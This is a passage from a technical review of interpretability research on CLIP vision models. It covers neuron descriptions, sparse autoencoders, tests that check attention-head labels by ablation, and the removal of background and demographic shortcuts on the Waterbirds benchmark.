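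Gandelsman and colleagues tested the descriptions by using them to try to fool the model. For a pair of classes, such as dog and deer, they took the 100 neurons that contributed most to telling the two apart and collected the words with the most weight in those neurons' descriptions. They used a language model to write scenes that combined these words with one of the classes, and an image generator to draw the scenes. Across five pairs of classes, between 5.3% and 22.7% of the pictures fooled the classifier, compared with at most 1.3% for random neurons and at most 6.3% for descriptions based on indirect effects.

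A simpler baseline ignored the neurons and used words close to the difference between the two class texts. It fooled the classifier 5.0% of the time for bird and frog, compared with 8.0% for the neuron method, though both figures varied a lot between runs. The gap was much wider for dog and deer, at 3.3% compared with 22.7%. The neuron descriptions therefore contain information about what the neurons do, although most of the pictures did not fool the model.

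### Learning features with a sparse autoencoder

If neurons mix concepts, one can try to separate them with a second network. A sparse autoencoder takes a vector x from inside the model and rewrites it as a sum of learned directions d₁, d₂ and so on, of which only a few should be active for any given input:

x ≈ b + f₁ d₁ + f₂ d₂ + …

The numbers f are the feature activations, and b is a constant vector. In the simplest version, training minimizes the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the sum of the activations, which pushes most of them to zero. TopK versions instead keep only the k largest activations. Matryoshka versions train one network to reconstruct x from nested sets of features, from small to large. The smallest sets should capture coarse concepts, and the features added in larger sets should capture detail.

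Three research teams trained such networks on CLIP. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues examined how precisely the features can change the model's output (*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, 2025). Pach, Karthik and colleagues measured how closely each feature corresponds to a single concept (*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, 2025). Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek counted the features they could name (*Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025).

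| Study | CLIP model | Vectors rewritten | Number of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | Token vectors after each layer | 49,152 |
| Pach and colleagues | ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels | Class token at four depths; final image vector | 768 to 65,536 |
| Zaigrajew and colleagues | ViT-L/14 and ViT-B/16 | Final image vector | 4,096 to 24,576 |

The first two studies compare their features with the individual numbers in a token's vector or in the image vector. The studies call these numbers neurons, but they are called coordinates below to distinguish them from the MLP neurons discussed so far.

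**Steerability.** Joseph and colleagues set one feature to a high value on every image patch and measured how CLIP's probabilities over 5,000 words changed. They scored the feature's steerability as the sum of the squared changes. The score is close to 1 if the feature moves all the probability to one word, and about 1/n if it spreads the probability evenly over n words. Of 12,000 features in the last layer, 1,322 scored above 0.10, and about 100, including a "dragon" feature, moved practically all the probability to one word. An "apache" feature spread the probability over helicopter words such as "aircraft" and "rescue".

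The score measures how concentrated the effect is, not whether the words are related. A feature that promoted only "carrot" and "organization" would get a good score. Conversely, one feature scored poorly even though it promoted the related words "sand", "desert", "beach" and "ground", probably because the vocabulary had no word for exactly what it represents.

Steering a sample of a quarter of the features, some 12,000, reached about 550 of the 5,000 words. Steering a quarter of the coordinates, 192, reached about 50. The coordinates reached more words per component, about one for every four coordinates against one for every 22 features. The benefit of the autoencoder here is that it offers many more components to choose from.

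To measure how consistently a neuron or learned feature responds to one concept, Pach and colleagues used a separate vision model to compute the similarity of every pair of images in a large collection. They then averaged these similarities, giving more weight to pairs in which both images strongly activated it. To check the score against human judgement, they showed people the images that most strongly activated each of two components and asked which set was more focused on one thing. People agreed with the score in 79% of 1,000 comparisons, but when the two scores were less than 0.1 apart, agreement was only 55.7%, little better than chance.

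The best features scored between 0.57 and 1.00, while the best original coordinates scored 0.01. On average, features scored 0.03 to 0.23 and coordinates scored 0.0135. The coordinates' scores are suspiciously similar across layers. Each coordinate has some value for every image, so its weighted average covers nearly all pairs of images and probably just measures their overall similarity. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of whether a coordinate's top images share a theme.

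Single features can still have clear effects. Pach and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the image tokens that CLIP passes to LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. They gave LLaVA a blank white image and asked for a love poem. As they turned up a "pencil" feature, the poem became increasingly about pencils. In a more systematic test, they raised one feature at a time and asked for one-word answers. The answers' similarity to the images that most activate the feature rose from 0.21 to 0.26. On this measure, random pairs of images and class names score 0.185, and correct pairs score 0.283.

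Zaigrajew and colleagues tried to name each feature that an autoencoder had learned from ViT-L/14's image vectors by finding the word whose text vector was closest to the feature's direction. They accepted a name only if the cosine similarity was above 0.42 and at least twice that of the next-best word, and if no other feature matched the word better. Of 6,144 features, 140 received names, including "smile", "germany" and "trio". Larger autoencoders did no better, and one with 24,576 features had only 121 named.

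These checks are strict, so the true number of meaningful features is probably higher. The vocabulary contains "blue", "blau" and "bleu", so a perfect feature for blue could fail because its second-best word is almost as close as the best. Still, someone who trains an autoencoder like this should expect most of its features to have no reliable name.

### What sparse autoencoders cost

An autoencoder doesn't reproduce its input exactly, and Pach and colleagues found a trade-off between the accuracy of the reproduction and the clarity of the features. The table shows their results for the final image vector, where k is the number of features allowed per picture.

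| k | Variance reproduced | Average one-concept score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.3% | 0.37 |
| 10 | 60.6% | 0.19 |
| 20 | 66.8% | 0.16 |
| 50 | 74.9% | 0.07 |

Whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce remains unexplained, and it could include the concept one is looking for. Zaigrajew and colleagues reduced this error to 0.7% of the variance with their Matryoshka design, but about 17% of the 6,144 features were then active for an average picture. That is over 1,000 features, more than the 768 numbers in the vector they were meant to explain. Joseph and colleagues found that patch tokens in ViT-B/32 also needed many active features, typically 300 to 700 each, compared with 20 to 50 for a token in GPT-2.

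Editing can also reduce accuracy. When Joseph and colleagues switched off 495 features associated with written words, ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.7 percentage points. But steering can improve accuracy. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) altered the class token of ViT-L/14 through an autoencoder trained separately for each dataset, and classification improved on all three datasets tested, though by less than with ViT-B/16.

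### Are neurons really polysemantic?

The usual argument for sparse autoencoders starts from superposition, the hypothesis that a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts in the same neuron. If the hypothesis is right, those concepts have to be separated before anyone can study them. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers behind the 2021 work on multimodal neurons, argued that the hypothesis is mostly wrong.

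In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata returns to InceptionV1, an image classifier that supplied some of the best-known examples of polysemantic neurons. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99–100% of those neurons were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also easy to interpret. The smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, whereas superposition predicts that they should mix more unrelated things.

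Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron first detects one thing and then comes to detect related things too. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the first and last would call the neuron polysemantic.

The essay's main figures come from versions of InceptionV1 and from two language models, Qwen3-32B and Kimi K3, not from CLIP models. The InceptionV1 result may not carry over to CLIP, because InceptionV1 learned to separate a fixed list of classes, while CLIP learned from captions that can mention almost anything and so has many more concepts to fit into its neurons. The figures also depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of Qwen3-32B's "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately)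 have one main job, but says that the exact number depends on the threshold.

More evidence followed in November, all of it from language models. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They found that most neurons have one dominant role, though they accept that some are polysemantic. In a pseudonymous reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the sparsity test on 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but more neurons in total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest, so there are more neurons to interpret for each prediction.

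In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the output. A neuron may fire on several unrelated inputs and still contribute only one concept each time. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

For CLIP, the question is still open. Neuron 2914's words include motorhome, yacht, cabriolet and stretch limousine, which are all vehicles for leisure or luxury, although the neuron looks polysemantic if one reads them as boats and cars. Bullmastiff, another of its words, is harder to fit into either reading. Cammarata's explanation would predict that the neuron first responded to one kind of vehicle and later to similar ones, which researchers could check by tracking it through training. The fooled classifier shows that some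 overlaps affect CLIP's decisions, whether or not the concepts are related.

The autoencoder studies can't settle the matter either, because they compare their features with coordinates, while Cammarata and Tigges defend MLP neurons. A fair test would apply the same measure to features and MLP neurons from the same CLIP model.

### Choosing between heads, neurons and features

Attention heads are the best place to start when looking for a broad property such as colour or location. There are few of them, and describing or removing one requires no extra training, although removing it may also remove other concepts.

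Neurons suit narrower concepts, especially when the component should be part of the model itself. The second-order method needs no training. A neuron's activations on the patches also show which part of the image is involved, so neurons are useful for segmentation. The computation can be slow, and Gandelsman and colleagues needed five days on one A100 GPU to ablate ViT-L/14 layer by layer.

A sparse autoencoder is worth training when one wants to control a specific concept separately and can tolerate some reconstruction error. It can learn features only for things its training images contain, so Joseph and colleagues trained extra autoencoders on photographs of faces and birds for their experiments on those subjects.

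Some evidence compares neurons with trained tools, but again only in language models. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. If that holds for CLIP, someone who only wants to edit a concept could try the neurons first and train an autoencoder if they prove too coarse. Another option is to train a small dictionary of features on the output of a single head, which splits up a broad head without changing the rest of the model.

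## Testing whether a located component does what its label says

A label such as "colours" starts as someone's interpretation of a short list of texts. Before switching off an attention head because of its label, researchers can test the label by rebuilding the model's output from the labelled directions, comparing the effect of ablating the head with that of ablating random heads, and editing the picture to see whether the head responds. These tests measure different things, so a head can pass one and fail another.

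### Rebuilding the output from the texts

Gandelsman and colleagues rebuilt each head's output from the texts assigned to it and measured accuracy. If accuracy stays high, the texts cover the directions that matter for the task. When the list of texts is long, this is weak evidence unless random vectors do clearly worse.

The test also does not use the one-word label, so renaming the colours head "furniture" would not change the rebuilt accuracy. A stricter version would keep only the texts that fit the label. If the head represents colour, those texts alone should preserve most of what it contributes to a task about colour.

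### Two ways of removing a head

In their 2023 ablations, Gandelsman and colleagues changed only the final sum, after every later layer had already used the head's original output. The alternative is to change the head's output while the network is running, so that later layers compute something different too:

change in image vector = change in the head's own term + changes in the terms of all later components

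Ablating a head's direct effect measures only what the head adds directly to the output, while ablating the head during the forward pass also measures its effect through later layers. For a head in layer 23 of ViT-L/14, the two methods should nearly agree, because only one MLP block and the final normalisation come after it. For a head in layer 20, the results can differ a lot, because three more attention layers come after it.

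The direct test is enough for someone who plans to remove a shortcut by editing the final sum, because it measures exactly that change and no later layer can undo it. If the plan is to alter the network's weights, the test needs to rerun the network.

Accuracy can rise after an ablation, but this doesn't prove that the head carried a shortcut. In *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) suppressed each of the 144 heads of a Chinese-language CLIP model, one at a time, during the forward pass. They multiplied the head's attention to image patches by 0.1 and rescaled the weights to add up to 1, which shifts attention to the class token. The best single suppression raised average recall in a text-to-image search from 79.9% to 81.1%. Suppressing together all the heads whose individual suppression had helped raised recall on separate test pictures from 81.1%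 to 82.6%.

The suppressed heads were chosen by score alone, without labels, so a gain of a point or two can't confirm a label. The gains also depend on the type of image. In an English-language CLIP model, suppressing one set of heads raised top-1 retrieval of natural images from 74.8% to 77.4% but lowered it for non-natural images from 17.1% to 14.6%.

### Self-repair

When a full ablation does little damage, the head may be unimportant, or later components may have compensated for its loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer in a language model, another layer compensated.

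Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured this for single heads in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. They define self-repair as the change in the model's score for the correct next word when a head is removed, minus the change in that head's direct effect on the score. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

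Across a million tokens of ordinary text, many heads of the language model Pythia-1B were partly repaired in this sense, but the amount varied widely between tokens. Sometimes the later layers overcorrected and the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of the repair to the final layer normalisation, which scales up everything else when a head's output is removed. That part should matter less for CLIP, because rescaling hardly affects its classifications. The milder damage from ablating the indirect effects of CLIP's layer-9 neurons suggests that the rest of the repair can matter.

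Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the parts that compensate for an ablated component were already counteracting it before the ablation, so "repair" may be the wrong word. Suppose a head adds 5 to the score for "dog", and a later neuron always subtracts 40% of what the head adds. Together they contribute 5 − 2 = 3. Removing the head therefore lowers the score by 3 instead of 5, even though the neuron still works the same way.

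To test this, Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of a key signal in four language models instead of deleting it. Of the 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 responded approximately in proportion, and 52 of those counteracted it. A component that switches on only when the signal is severely disrupted would have stayed flat and then jumped. The experiments cover one true-or-false task, and CLIP may not behave the same way. If it does, a head's direct effect and the result of full ablation are both correct, because the first measures the head's gross contribution and the second its net contribution.

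They also point out that, in any ablation study, replacing a signal with zero, with its average or with its value from another input removes different amounts of it, and that these amounts vary from input to input. Two studies that "remove" the same head may therefore disagree even if both were done correctly.

Freezing later heads can show whether they pass on an earlier head's effect. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) reports an experiment that removed one head while holding four later heads at their original outputs. On the fifth of the data most affected by dust, freezing these four reduced the damage from the removal by only 3%. Freezing heads disturbs the network even when they play no part in the effect, so the experiment also froze four comparison heads from the same blocks, which increased the damage by 4%. The first four heads therefore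 passed on little of the effect.

### Why the random heads must come from the same layers

Removing any late head may do some damage, so showing that a particular head is special requires removing other heads too and getting a different result.

The other heads should come from the same layers. Nearly half of all random draws of four heads from the 24 layers of ViT-L/14 would include none from the last four layers, so almost any set of late heads would look important by comparison.

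*Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* has a good example of a matched control. Yasser and colleagues suspected that four heads carried gender information, two in layer 21, one in layer 22 and one in layer 23. They compared these with ten random sets of four heads, each with the same number from each layer. They measured bias with Cramér's V, which is 0 if the predicted occupation doesn't depend on gender and 1 if it depends completely on gender.

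| Heads ablated | Bias before | Bias after | Bias after ablating random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four suspected gender heads | 0.381 | 0.362 | 0.381 ± 0.002 |
| Three suspected age heads | 0.224 | 0.222 | 0.226 ± 0.001 |

Yasser and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the thresholds for selecting heads using the same pictures as for the final result. They tried 2,400 combinations and kept the one that reduced bias most without lowering accuracy. The random sets were not chosen this way. If the results of random sets follow a bell curve, the best of 2,400 independent sets would beat the average by about 3.5 standard deviations through luck alone. The gender heads beat the average by more than nine standard deviations, so that result probably holds. The age heads beat it by about four, so luck could explain most of their advantage, which is also small enough for rounding to matter.

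### The Concept Consistency Score

The Concept Consistency Score is the number of a head's five texts that fit its label, as judged by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet. Because the score is based only on texts, Madasu and colleagues (2025) used ablation to test whether it relates to anything the model does. They tested six models, one OpenAI and one OpenCLIP version each of ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14. In each model, they set the attention weights of the high-scoring heads (all five texts fit) to zero during the forward pass, and separately did the same for the low-scoring heads (at most one fits).

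The table shows by how many percentage points this lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. The head counts follow from the published distribution of scores.

| Model | Heads removed, high / low | CIFAR-10 loss, high / low | CIFAR-100 loss, high / low |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 8 / 4 | 4.4 / 2.1 | 9.0 / 2.7 |
| ViT-B/32, DataComp | 11 / 8 | 1.6 / 1.6 | 1.8 / 1.2 |
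| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 10 / 4 | 14.2 / 1.7 | 16.5 / 2.8 |
| ViT-B/16, LAION | 13 / 6 | 3.9 / 7.4 | 11.4 / 4.4 |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 16 / 11 | 0.7 / 1.0 | 2.6 / 0.7 |
| ViT-L/14, LAION | 21 / 3 | 1.8 / 0.1 | 3.3 / 0.1 |

Madasu and colleagues conclude that high-scoring heads are critical to performance. On CIFAR-100, removing the high-scoring heads reduced performance more than removing the low-scoring ones in every model, but there were also more of them, up to seven times as many. Dividing each loss by the number of heads removed is a crude correction, since the losses may not add up, but it nearly eliminates the difference for the DataComp model and the LAION ViT-B/16. On CIFAR-10, removing the low-scoring heads reduced performance as much or more in three of the six models, which suggests that a head can matter a great deal even if its label doesn't fit.

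Comparing against randomly chosen heads is fairer. Madasu and colleagues removed an equal number of other heads at random, in five separate draws. This caused only minor losses, clearly smaller than those from removing the high-scoring heads, though the difference shrank in the larger models.

The random draws matched the number of heads but not their layers. In OpenAI's ViT-B/16, the most affected model, six of the ten high-scoring heads are in the last layer. Random draws from the remaining heads of the last four layers would include fewer than two from the last layer on average. Some of the difference may therefore come from where the heads are, regardless of what they encode.

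A better test of the labels is to remove heads with different labels and compare the effects on one task. In the same ViT-B/16, removing high-scoring "locations" heads lowered accuracy at recognising the country of a photograph from 22.8% to 14.1%, while removing heads for unrelated concepts, such as animals, had little effect. This model has only one high-scoring head labelled "Locations" and one labelled "Animals", and both are in the last layer, so a difference in layer doesn't explain the result. The heads' general importance can't explain it either, because the loss of accuracy depends on whether the label fits the task.

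Madasu and colleagues also found that high-scoring heads contribute to social bias. They used the models to rank face photographs against neutral texts about 104 occupations, then computed MaxSkew, which rises as one group becomes over-represented among the top results. On the FairFace dataset, removing the high-scoring heads lowered gender skew in all six models and race skew in five. For ViT-L/14 trained on LAION, race skew fell from 61.9 to 55.6 and gender skew from 43.0 to 39.2. On a second dataset, gender skew fell from 4.05 to 1.22 for OpenAI's ViT-B/32 but rose from 0.81 to 2.03 for its ViT-B/16.

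They report no random-head comparison for the bias measurements. Damage that makes a model worse at matching pictures with occupations may also make it rank faces more evenly. Race skew fell most in the ViT-B/16 that lost 16.5 points on CIFAR-100. The results are compatible with high-scoring heads carrying bias, but they don't show that these heads carry more of it than others in the same layers.

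### Editing the picture

One can also test a component by removing the concept from the image and checking whether the component still responds. Unlike ablation, this leaves the network unchanged. It tests what activates the component, but not whether the rest of the model uses its output.

In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) ran chest X-rays through a ViT-Base/16, which is not a CLIP model and was trained on ImageNet, not on X-rays. On the first X-ray they examined, one head, L8H10, gave 34.6% of its attention to a single patch containing text in the corner. In 123 of 200 X-rays, it attended at least twice as strongly to the top-left corner as to the central area containing the lungs.

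They first covered the corner with a flat grey square, but attention to the corner went up because the square stood out. They then filled the corner with realistic tissue texture, and attention to it fell in 158 of the 200 images. In at least 35 of those, the head had not favoured the corner to begin with, so attention to the lungs is a better measure. It rose by a factor of 1.52 on average in the 123 images where the head had favoured the corner, and stayed level (0.99) in the others.

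Next, they ablated L8H10 in two classifiers, also not CLIP models, that other developers had fine-tuned on chest X-rays. If the head fed a shortcut, predictions should have changed more in the affected images, but they did not change significantly more in either classifier (p = 0.340 and p = 0.435).

Muhumuza and Kalenzi attribute this to redundancy: other components also carry the annotation, so removing one doesn't hurt the classifier. To support this, they ablated L8H10 together with L7H2 and L9H3. Twice as many predictions changed, but they still changed no more often in affected images (9.8%) than in the others (11.7%). They conclude that this rules out a weak signal. That conclusion is too strong, because it is doubtful that L7H2 and L9H3 carry the annotation. Their strongest attention to any patch was about 0.09, which is ordinary for this network.

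A simpler reading is that L8H10 attends to high-contrast corners and the classifiers make little use of its output. Attention weights show where a head reads from, but they don't measure how much its output affects the prediction. The grey square supports "contrast" over "text" as the label. The test was also weak, because only ten predictions changed in the first classifier and one in the second, too few to reveal anything but a very large difference between the groups.

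Erasing the annotation and measuring the classifier's diagnosis could distinguish between these interpretations. If the diagnosis changes even though ablating the head has no effect, other components must encode the annotation. If it doesn't change, these classifiers probably weren't relying on the annotation.

### Testing on more than one kind of picture

A head may pass every test on one dataset and still do something different on other data. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) describe a tool they built at Anthropic for viewing what a language model's attention heads do across a broad range of text. They conclude that a head's behaviour on broad data rarely matches what a narrow task suggests.

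One attention head in Claude Haiku 3.5 was known for helping to track the width of a line of text. It also does unrelated jobs that this label leaves out, connecting the two pieces into which the model splits years such as 1776 and connecting the pieces of long words. Another head was known for picking the answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of its strongest examples were multiple-choice questions. That label was too narrow, since the head seems to have a more general role in finding relevant earlier content to repeat.

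CLIP heads may differ, but researchers also choose and test their labels on particular image collections. Someone who has tested a "background" head only on birds doesn't know what switching it off will do for street scenes or medical images.

### A checklist before acting on a label

- Look at the head's strongest images in a broad collection, not just in the dataset with the problem.
- Ablate in the same way as the planned edit, either in the final sum or during the forward pass.
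- Compare with several random sets of heads, equal in number and from the same layers. If a search picked the suspects, run the same search on the random sets or measure the result on new images.
- Test one task that should suffer if the label is right and one that shouldn't.
- Edit the concept out of the picture, and record the model's final answer as well as the head's response.
- If ablation has no effect, check for redundancy and for too few images before calling the head harmless.

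## Removing background and demographic shortcuts

A model that recognises waterbirds partly by the water around them will do well on ordinary photographs but badly on a duck in a forest. Testing whether switching off some heads helps requires pictures of birds outside their usual surroundings, and enough of them to measure accuracy on that group separately.

### The Waterbirds test

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset for studying background shortcuts. It combines bird photographs from one collection with backgrounds from another, so that any bird can appear on water or on land. The model has to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In two of the four groups, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, the background points to the wrong answer. These two groups make up only 240 of the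 4,795 training images, and 56 of those 240 show waterbirds on land.

A model can have high average accuracy even if it depends completely on the background, so the usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four groups. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds in the ordinary way, and it reached 97.3% on average but 60.0% on its worst group. Training to minimise the worst group's loss, and stopping early, raised worst-group accuracy to 86.0% but lowered the average to 93.2%.

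A zero-shot CLIP model never trains on these images, so any link it makes between water and waterbirds comes from web pictures and their captions. Its worst group is therefore not necessarily the one with 56 training images.

Average accuracies on Waterbirds are hard to compare between papers. According to *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022), the test set has equally many images on each background within each class, but the paper's averages weight the four groups by their share of the training set. A ViT-L/14 that scores between 93% and 95% on the matched groups and 48% and 66% on the mismatched ones has a plain test average of 73.1%. With training-set weights, its average would be above 90%, because 95% of the weight would go to the matched groups.

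### Switching off the location heads

Gandelsman and colleagues published the first such method for CLIP in 2023. They mean-ablated the direct effects of every late head they had labelled "geolocation" or "image location", which requires no training and no Waterbirds labels. As a control, they ablated ten random heads in each of five trials and reported the best result.

| Model | Unaltered | Best of five random ablations | Location heads ablated |
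|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 45.6 | 52.3 (+6.7) | 57.5 (+11.9) |
| ViT-L/14 | 47.7 | 57.7 (+10.0) | 72.9 (+25.2) |
| ViT-H/14 | 37.2 | 37.0 (−0.2) | 43.3 (+6.1) |

The figures are worst-group accuracies in per cent, with the change from the unaltered model in brackets. The most often quoted result is the 25.2-point gain on ViT-L/14, but ablating random heads gained 10.0 points on the same model, or 40% as much. On ViT-B/16, random ablation gained 6.7 points, more than half the gain from ablating the chosen heads. The random results are the best of five draws, which favours the random heads, yet the chosen heads still did better on all three models. The size of the random gain still needs explaining.

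The random draws may have included location heads. The 2025 labelling assigns that label to at least ten of the 64 late heads in ViT-L/14, so ten random late heads would include one or two of them on average. Worst-group accuracy may also depend on more than the background. The unaltered ViT-L/14 misclassifies over half of the landbirds on water as waterbirds. Any edit that moves all scores slightly towards "landbird" will improve accuracy on this group, even if the model relies on the background as much as before. Such an edit would also make the model worse at recognising waterbirds, so comparing all four groups before and after the ablation would help detect it.

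| Model | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird on water | Landbird on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 86.1 → 80.5 | 63.5 → 81.6 | 45.6 → 57.5 | 96.1 → 94.3 |
| ViT-L/14 | 93.1 → 92.1 | 66.2 → 77.8 | 47.7 → 72.9 | 94.8 → 94.9 |
| ViT-H/14 | 69.8 → 62.3 | 37.2 → 43.3 | 71.0 → 87.9 | 96.4 → 98.0 |

In ViT-L/14, accuracy improves on both mismatched groups and barely changes on the matched groups. A general shift towards one class couldn't produce this pattern, so the ablation reduced the model's reliance on the background. Some reliance remains, since accuracy on landbirds is still 22 points higher on land than on water.

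ViT-H/14's accuracy on waterbirds on water fell by 7.5 points while both landbird groups improved, which suggests that its predictions shifted somewhat towards "landbird". But the accuracy gap between waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land also shrank, from 32.6 points to 19.0, so the model depends less on the background than before. Its worst-group accuracy is still only 43.3% because it is biased against predicting "waterbird".

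### Removing a direction from the whole vector

Roboshot, introduced in *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models* (Adila, Shin and colleagues, 2023), instead leaves the heads unchanged and removes the background from the final image vector. It prompts a language model for misleading differences between the classes, such as "water background" and "land background", and for true differences, such as beak length. Subtracting the text vectors of the two descriptions in each pair gives a direction. Roboshot removes the misleading directions from the image vector and doubles its component along the helpful ones.

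Their worked example has two axes, one running from land to water and the other from waterbird to landbird. An image of a landbird on water has the vector (0.7, 0.3). The text vectors are (−0.4, 0.6) for "landbird" and (0.4, −0.6) for "waterbird". The "landbird" vector points partly toward land because captions about landbirds tend to go with pictures of land. The image's dot products with the two text vectors are −0.1 and 0.1, so the model incorrectly classifies the bird as a waterbird.

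Suppose the language model's misleading direction is v = (0.9, 0.1), slightly off the true background axis. Removing it means subtracting (⟨x, v⟩ / ⟨v, v⟩) v from the image vector x. Here ⟨x, v⟩ is 0.66 and ⟨v, v⟩ is 0.82, so the vector becomes (−0.02, 0.22). Its dot product is now 0.14 with "landbird" and −0.14 with "waterbird", so the image is correctly classified as a landbird. An inexact direction is enough if removing it takes away much more of the background than of the bird.

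*Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (2023) removes the direction from the class texts instead. If the columns of a matrix A are text vectors that describe the shortcut, the projection

P₀ = I − A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ

removes everything that they span. In the example, removing the background axis turns the text vector for "landbird" into (0, 0.6), and the water in the picture no longer affects the score. For dot products it makes no difference whether one projects the image or the text, since ⟨P₀x, t⟩ equals ⟨x, P₀t⟩. The two methods differ in how they choose the directions. The version called Ortho-Cali adjusts the projection with pairs of prompts that name the same class with different backgrounds, which should end up with nearly the same vector.

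Learned concepts can also supply the directions. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) rewrites an image vector as a sum of a few concepts. For images of waterbirds on land, removing the background concepts raised the accuracy of a classifier trained on CLIP's vectors from 48% to 60%. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) reports a 22.6% improvement in zero-shot worst-group accuracy from a similar edit.

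All these methods treat the image vector as a whole. If the direction for "long beak" overlaps with the one for "water", which is likely when long-beaked birds mostly stand in water, editing it changes both. Using individual attention heads can separate the two, provided that different heads encode the bird and the background.

### How Locate-Then-Correct finds the heads

In *Debiasing CLIP*, Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025) object that labelling heads by hand is slow and that two people may disagree about the same list of texts. Their method, Locate-Then-Correct (LTC), uses the model's mistakes to find the heads. The work appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 as *Locate then Correct*.

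LTC starts by measuring how far each head pushes an image towards the right class. Write c for the head's contribution to the image vector, t for the text vector of the right class and t′ for that of the other class. The push is

V = ⟨c, t⟩ − ⟨c, t′⟩

For a landbird on water, a head that carries the shape of the bird should have a positive V, and a head that carries the background a negative one. On a landbird on land both would be positive, and nothing would distinguish them. LTC therefore uses only the mismatched images, in these steps:

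1. Divide the mismatched images into those the model classifies wrongly and those it classifies rightly.
2. For each image, give one point to the head that pushes hardest towards the answer the model gave.
3. Within each set, divide each head's points by the number of images. The results are shares that add up to 1.
4. Subtract each head's share on the successes from its share on the errors. If the difference exceeds a threshold, mark the head as spurious.
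5. Subtract the other way round to find the heads that carry the class.

The threshold is 1 divided by the number of heads that won at least one point in either set.

Suppose three heads have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on the errors and 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 on the successes. The threshold is 1/3. Errors minus successes gives 0.4, −0.4 and 0, so head 1 is spurious. Successes minus errors gives −0.4, 0.4 and 0, so head 2 carries class information. LTC leaves head 3 unchanged because its share is the same on errors and successes.

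Step 2 resolves an ambiguity in the preprint. The preprint's formula measures the push towards the true class even when the model is wrong, so the point would go to the head that pushed most towards the right answer. But the argument for the method only works if background heads get the points on errors because they push towards the wrong answer.

Yeo and colleagues found that restricting the search to mismatched images matters a great deal for the smallest model, ViT-B/16. Searching all the images lowered its worst-group accuracy from 73.3% to 15%, because the search mixed up the two kinds of head. On ViT-L/14, both searches found the same heads.

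### What it does with them

LTC mean-ablates the spurious heads, as in the first recipe. It also strengthens the class heads with Roboshot's doubling step. GPT-4o lists visual differences between the classes, and each pair of texts gives a direction u of length 1. The head's contribution c then becomes

c + ⟨c, u⟩ u

If c is (3, 4) and u is (1, 0), the result is (6, 4). The edit doubles the head's existing contribution along u, keeping its sign, and leaves the rest unchanged. Both steps apply to every image in the same way, so group labels are unnecessary once the heads are known.

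In ViT-L/14, LTC marks one head as spurious and two as carrying the class. Yeo and colleagues argue that the heads they ablate carry the association between background and bird rather than the background itself. They searched for heads that help the model name the background and found different ones, and ablating those hurt its ability to do so much more. If they are right, LTC can remove the shortcut and leave the model able to describe the scene. But several heads may carry the background, and the model may be able to name it without one of them, so the experiment doesn't show that the ablated heads carry only the association.

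### Results on Waterbirds

Yeo and colleagues tested three OpenCLIP models. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy.

| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 49.7 / 72.1 | 44.5 / 72.3 | 50.3 / 69.5 |
| First recipe, re-run | 62.3 / 76.7 | 61.8 / 78.5 | 58.7 / 71.5 |
| Roboshot | 57.5 / 63.0 | 70.5 / 79.0 | 60.7 / 71.6 |
| Ortho-Cali | 68.1 / 73.3 | 73.3 / 78.6 | 18.1 / 41.9 |
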